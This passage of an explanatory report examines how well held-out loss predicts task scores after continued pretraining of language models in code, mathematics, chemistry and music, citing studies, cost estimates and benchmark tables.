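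The study doesn't establish how to convert loss into a score, because it chose the lowest loss and the highest score separately, so the two numbers for a given budget may come from different checkpoints.

### The break-even point for serving costs

Training a specialized 1-billion-parameter model from scratch costs more than applying continued pretraining (CPT) to an existing 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. DatologyAI estimates that the savings cover the extra cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A rough count of operations puts the break-even point at 300 billion tokens, which is within an order of magnitude of that estimate. Training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D training tokens, or 1.2 × 10²¹ here, and the smaller model then uses about 4 × 10⁹ fewer operations per token.

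An organization that processes 100 million tokens a day would need 27 years to process a trillion. The estimate is therefore relevant to companies that serve a model to very many users, and hardly to a single hospital or law firm. It also assumes that the two models are equally good, which was true only on proofs. The 3-billion-parameter model in the comparison was trained on 200 billion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used for CPT was trained on 6 trillion. A downloaded model would probably be much stronger than the one in the study.

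### When repetition raises both the loss and the score

DatologyAI stopped CPT when the held-out loss was lowest, but this may be too early for some tasks. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.5 billion tokens of general text, repeated 64 times. Its held-out loss eventually began to rise, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

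A multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the lowest loss. Suppose the right option has a loss of 2.0 and the best wrong option has a loss of 1.9, so the model picks the wrong one. If repeating the training data raises these losses to 2.5 and 3.0, the model predicts both texts less well but now picks the right answer. Ni and colleagues found that after the held-out loss began to rise, the losses on right and wrong options both rose, and the gap between them kept growing.

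A similar delay occurred in code. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 billion tokens, nearly all Python, for about 150 passes. Its held-out loss began to rise early, but its scores on programming tests fell only later. A mixture chosen by the overfitting law could therefore contain less specialist text than is best for the task. None of these models went through CPT, so a developer with scarce text should save checkpoints past the lowest loss and test them.

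The paper is mainly about diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order and tolerate far more repetition of training data than ordinary models do. They scored higher than ordinary models when trained on small datasets, but needed at least 100 times as much training computation to reach their full potential.

### Programs and proofs that must be entirely right

A program with one wrong operator can fail every test, and a proof with one invalid step is invalid. A small change in average loss can therefore change the success rate greatly or not at all.

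Suppose a correct program has 200 tokens. The model predicts 190 of them with certainty and each of the other 10 with probability 0.8. The average loss is 0.011 nats per token, and the chance of a fully correct program is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If CPT raises each 0.8 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only 0.006 nats per token, but the chance of a fully correct program rises to 35%.

Now suppose that one of the ten decisions requires an unfamiliar library function, so the model gives the correct choice a probability of only 0.01, compared with 0.9 for each of the other nine. If CPT raises those nine probabilities to 0.99, the average loss falls by 0.004, nearly as much as before, but the success rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

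Repeated attempts can reveal this unevenness between problems. Suppose a model solves 6% of a set of problems in one attempt and 44% within 32 attempts. If every problem had the same 6% chance, 32 independent attempts would solve 86%, so the model must have almost no chance on many of the problems and a much better chance than 6% on others. A single average loss can't distinguish the two groups. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two scores on its reasoning puzzles, the accuracy of a single attempt and the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts.

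Loss can also penalize a model that would write a correct program. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and a model's loss on the reference solution is higher if it assigns more probability to a different variable name.

### Loss and scores in code

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of code and tested 20 checkpoints. They used rank correlation to compare the checkpoints' scores with their loss on ordinary held-out code and on reference solutions to the test problems. A correlation of 1 means that lower loss always went with a higher score.

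| Test | Ordinary held-out code | Reference solutions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| MBPP, basic Python problems | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| CrossCodeEval, completing code that depends on other files | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| DS-1000, data science | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Bird-SQL, database queries | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The correlations are high partly because everything improves during a run. Training loss also tracked the scores well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.91, so the weak result for held-out code is strange and may come from a noisy held-out set. The reference solutions tracked the scores better than training loss or held-out code on every test.

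Xing and colleagues then used the reference solutions to choose text for CPT. They measured how much one training step on each of 20,000 code files lowered the loss on the solutions, then continued training on either the half that lowered it most or the half that lowered it least. The first half gave higher scores on most tests. But the files that helped with HumanEval tended to hurt DS-1000, so the loss on one kind of programming problem is a poor guide to performance on another. A software company could use its own accepted changes as the reference solutions if it kept them out of the training text.

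Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has the most direct evidence linking CPT loss to coding ability. Cursor, which makes a code editor, applied its CPT recipe to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of compute, gave each version a little instruction tuning, and then trained them all with identical reinforcement learning. The version with the lowest loss got the highest reward. This supports using loss as a guide, but Cursor tested only three versions and measured their loss after instruction tuning.

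Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4, a general model. Reinforcement learning contributed to the 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5, and Cursor doesn't report how much came from continued pretraining alone. The benchmark's median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests of software repair.

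The choice of code can matter as much as its amount. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compares two runs that trained Qwen2-7B on 20 billion tokens, 20% of them code. The run with filtered code scored 39.3 on HumanEval, and the run with code that a language model had cleaned up and rewritten scored 49.6. Both runs had the same model size, token count and mixture ratio, so the mixture law could distinguish them only through separate constants for each code collection. Losses on two different collections aren't comparable, so a developer choosing between them would need to measure both models on the same reference solutions.

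*CritiQ* (2025) reports a smaller run in which CPT on code raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's HumanEval score from 28.7 to 31.7, which is 5 more problems out of 164. The model's MBPP score rose from 48.9 to 56.6.

### Loss and scores in mathematics

Zhou and colleagues used loss forecasts to choose a learning rate and batch size, then tested the choice on real tasks. Their continual pretraining run used 55 billion tokens, of which 9% were mathematics and 9% code. The table gives results for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token.

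| Setting | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from the loss forecast | 66.7 | 46.3 | 57.9 |
| Somewhat lower learning rate | 68.8 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Larger batch | 70.8 | 45.7 | 57.7 |
| Smaller batch | 67.4 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| Much higher learning rate | 54.0 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

The forecast was useful in avoiding the bad setting. Among the reasonable settings, the one it chose had the best average score, but by too little to mean much, and it did worst of the four on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. A developer who cared only about mathematics would have preferred the larger batch.

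The mixture ratio creates a trade-off in scores like the one in loss. *Diffract* (2026) covers CPT of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10, 20 or 50 billion tokens, with 0 to 100% of the text being mathematics. A larger mathematics share raised scores on GSM8K and MATH but usually lowered accuracy on general language tests. Longer runs gave better combinations of mathematics scores and general accuracy. The comparison requires exact answers, so it is a harder test than DatologyAI's four-option version of MATH.

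Training on text from one domain can also improve scores in another. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports MATH scores of 40.6 after training on 100 billion tokens of a mathematics collection and 44.2 after training on 300 billion tokens of a slightly different version. Scores on a programming test also rose, from 34.8 to 37.2, and the researchers attribute the strong code results to program fragments in the mathematics pages. A forecast of mathematics loss would miss the programming benefit.

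A high starting loss does not guarantee a large gain. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) describes continued pretraining of small models on 100 million tokens from several corpora, two of them mathematical. Held-out loss fell on every corpus, but the corpora with the highest starting loss didn't always improve the most. The experiment did not include task scores.

### Benchmarks for chemistry and music

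DatologyAI's chemistry scores come from the general-chemistry part of ChemBench, which compares language models with human chemists. These questions don't test whether a model can plan a synthesis or predict the outcome of an unfamiliar reaction. DatologyAI trained on educational, reasoning and instruction material, while the mixture law's chemistry fit used research preprints. For both reasons, its scores are weak evidence of how useful the law's forecasts are.

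Scaling laws for music are older than those for most specialist fields. *MuPT* (2024) trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of ABC notation, which writes tunes as plain text. It fitted a scaling law to models with 190 million to 1.07 billion parameters, then used the law to plan two larger models with 1.97 and 4.23 billion. It also trained on repeated subsets of about 2 and 8 billion tokens to study scarce data. It judged the law by its errors in predicting held-out loss.

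Several benchmarks test what models know about written music, including MusicTheoryBench and ABC-Eval, which has ten tasks on ABC notation. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) notes that these benchmarks mainly cover Western tonal music. *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?* (2026) reports that models recognize musical features better than they reason about them. Methods for judging generated scores lag behind those for audio. Researchers combine checks that the notation is valid with hand-made statistics and human judgment.

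Some of these checks are as strict as a programming test. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026), a tune scores zero if software can't read it, for example because the header gives the note length as 8 instead of 1/8. A model with a very low average loss on ABC notation could fail for that reason alone, or could write a valid tune that nobody would want to hear.

| Field | Loss forecast tested | Task score tested | Result |
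|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Mixture law on source code | HumanEval, MBPP and others after CPT; coding reward after reinforcement learning | Lower loss went with higher reward in Cursor's three versions; rewritten code gained 10 points over filtered code at the same token count |
| Mathematics | Mixture law; overfitting law on proofs | MATH with four options; GSM8K and MATH with exact answers | Early mixing gained up to 6 points on MATH; the loss-based settings of Zhou and colleagues avoided a bad run but did not give the best GSM8K score; no whole proofs tested |
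| Chemistry | Mixture law on preprints; overfitting law on mostly educational text | General-chemistry questions from ChemBench | Early mixing lowered loss by 0.8% and usually raised scores; no laboratory or synthesis tasks tested |
| Music | Mixture law; MuPT's law; overfitting law, including a forecast for a 10% share | MusicTheoryBench | Early mixing lowered loss by 2.0% and raised scores by up to 4 points; DatologyAI did not test composition |
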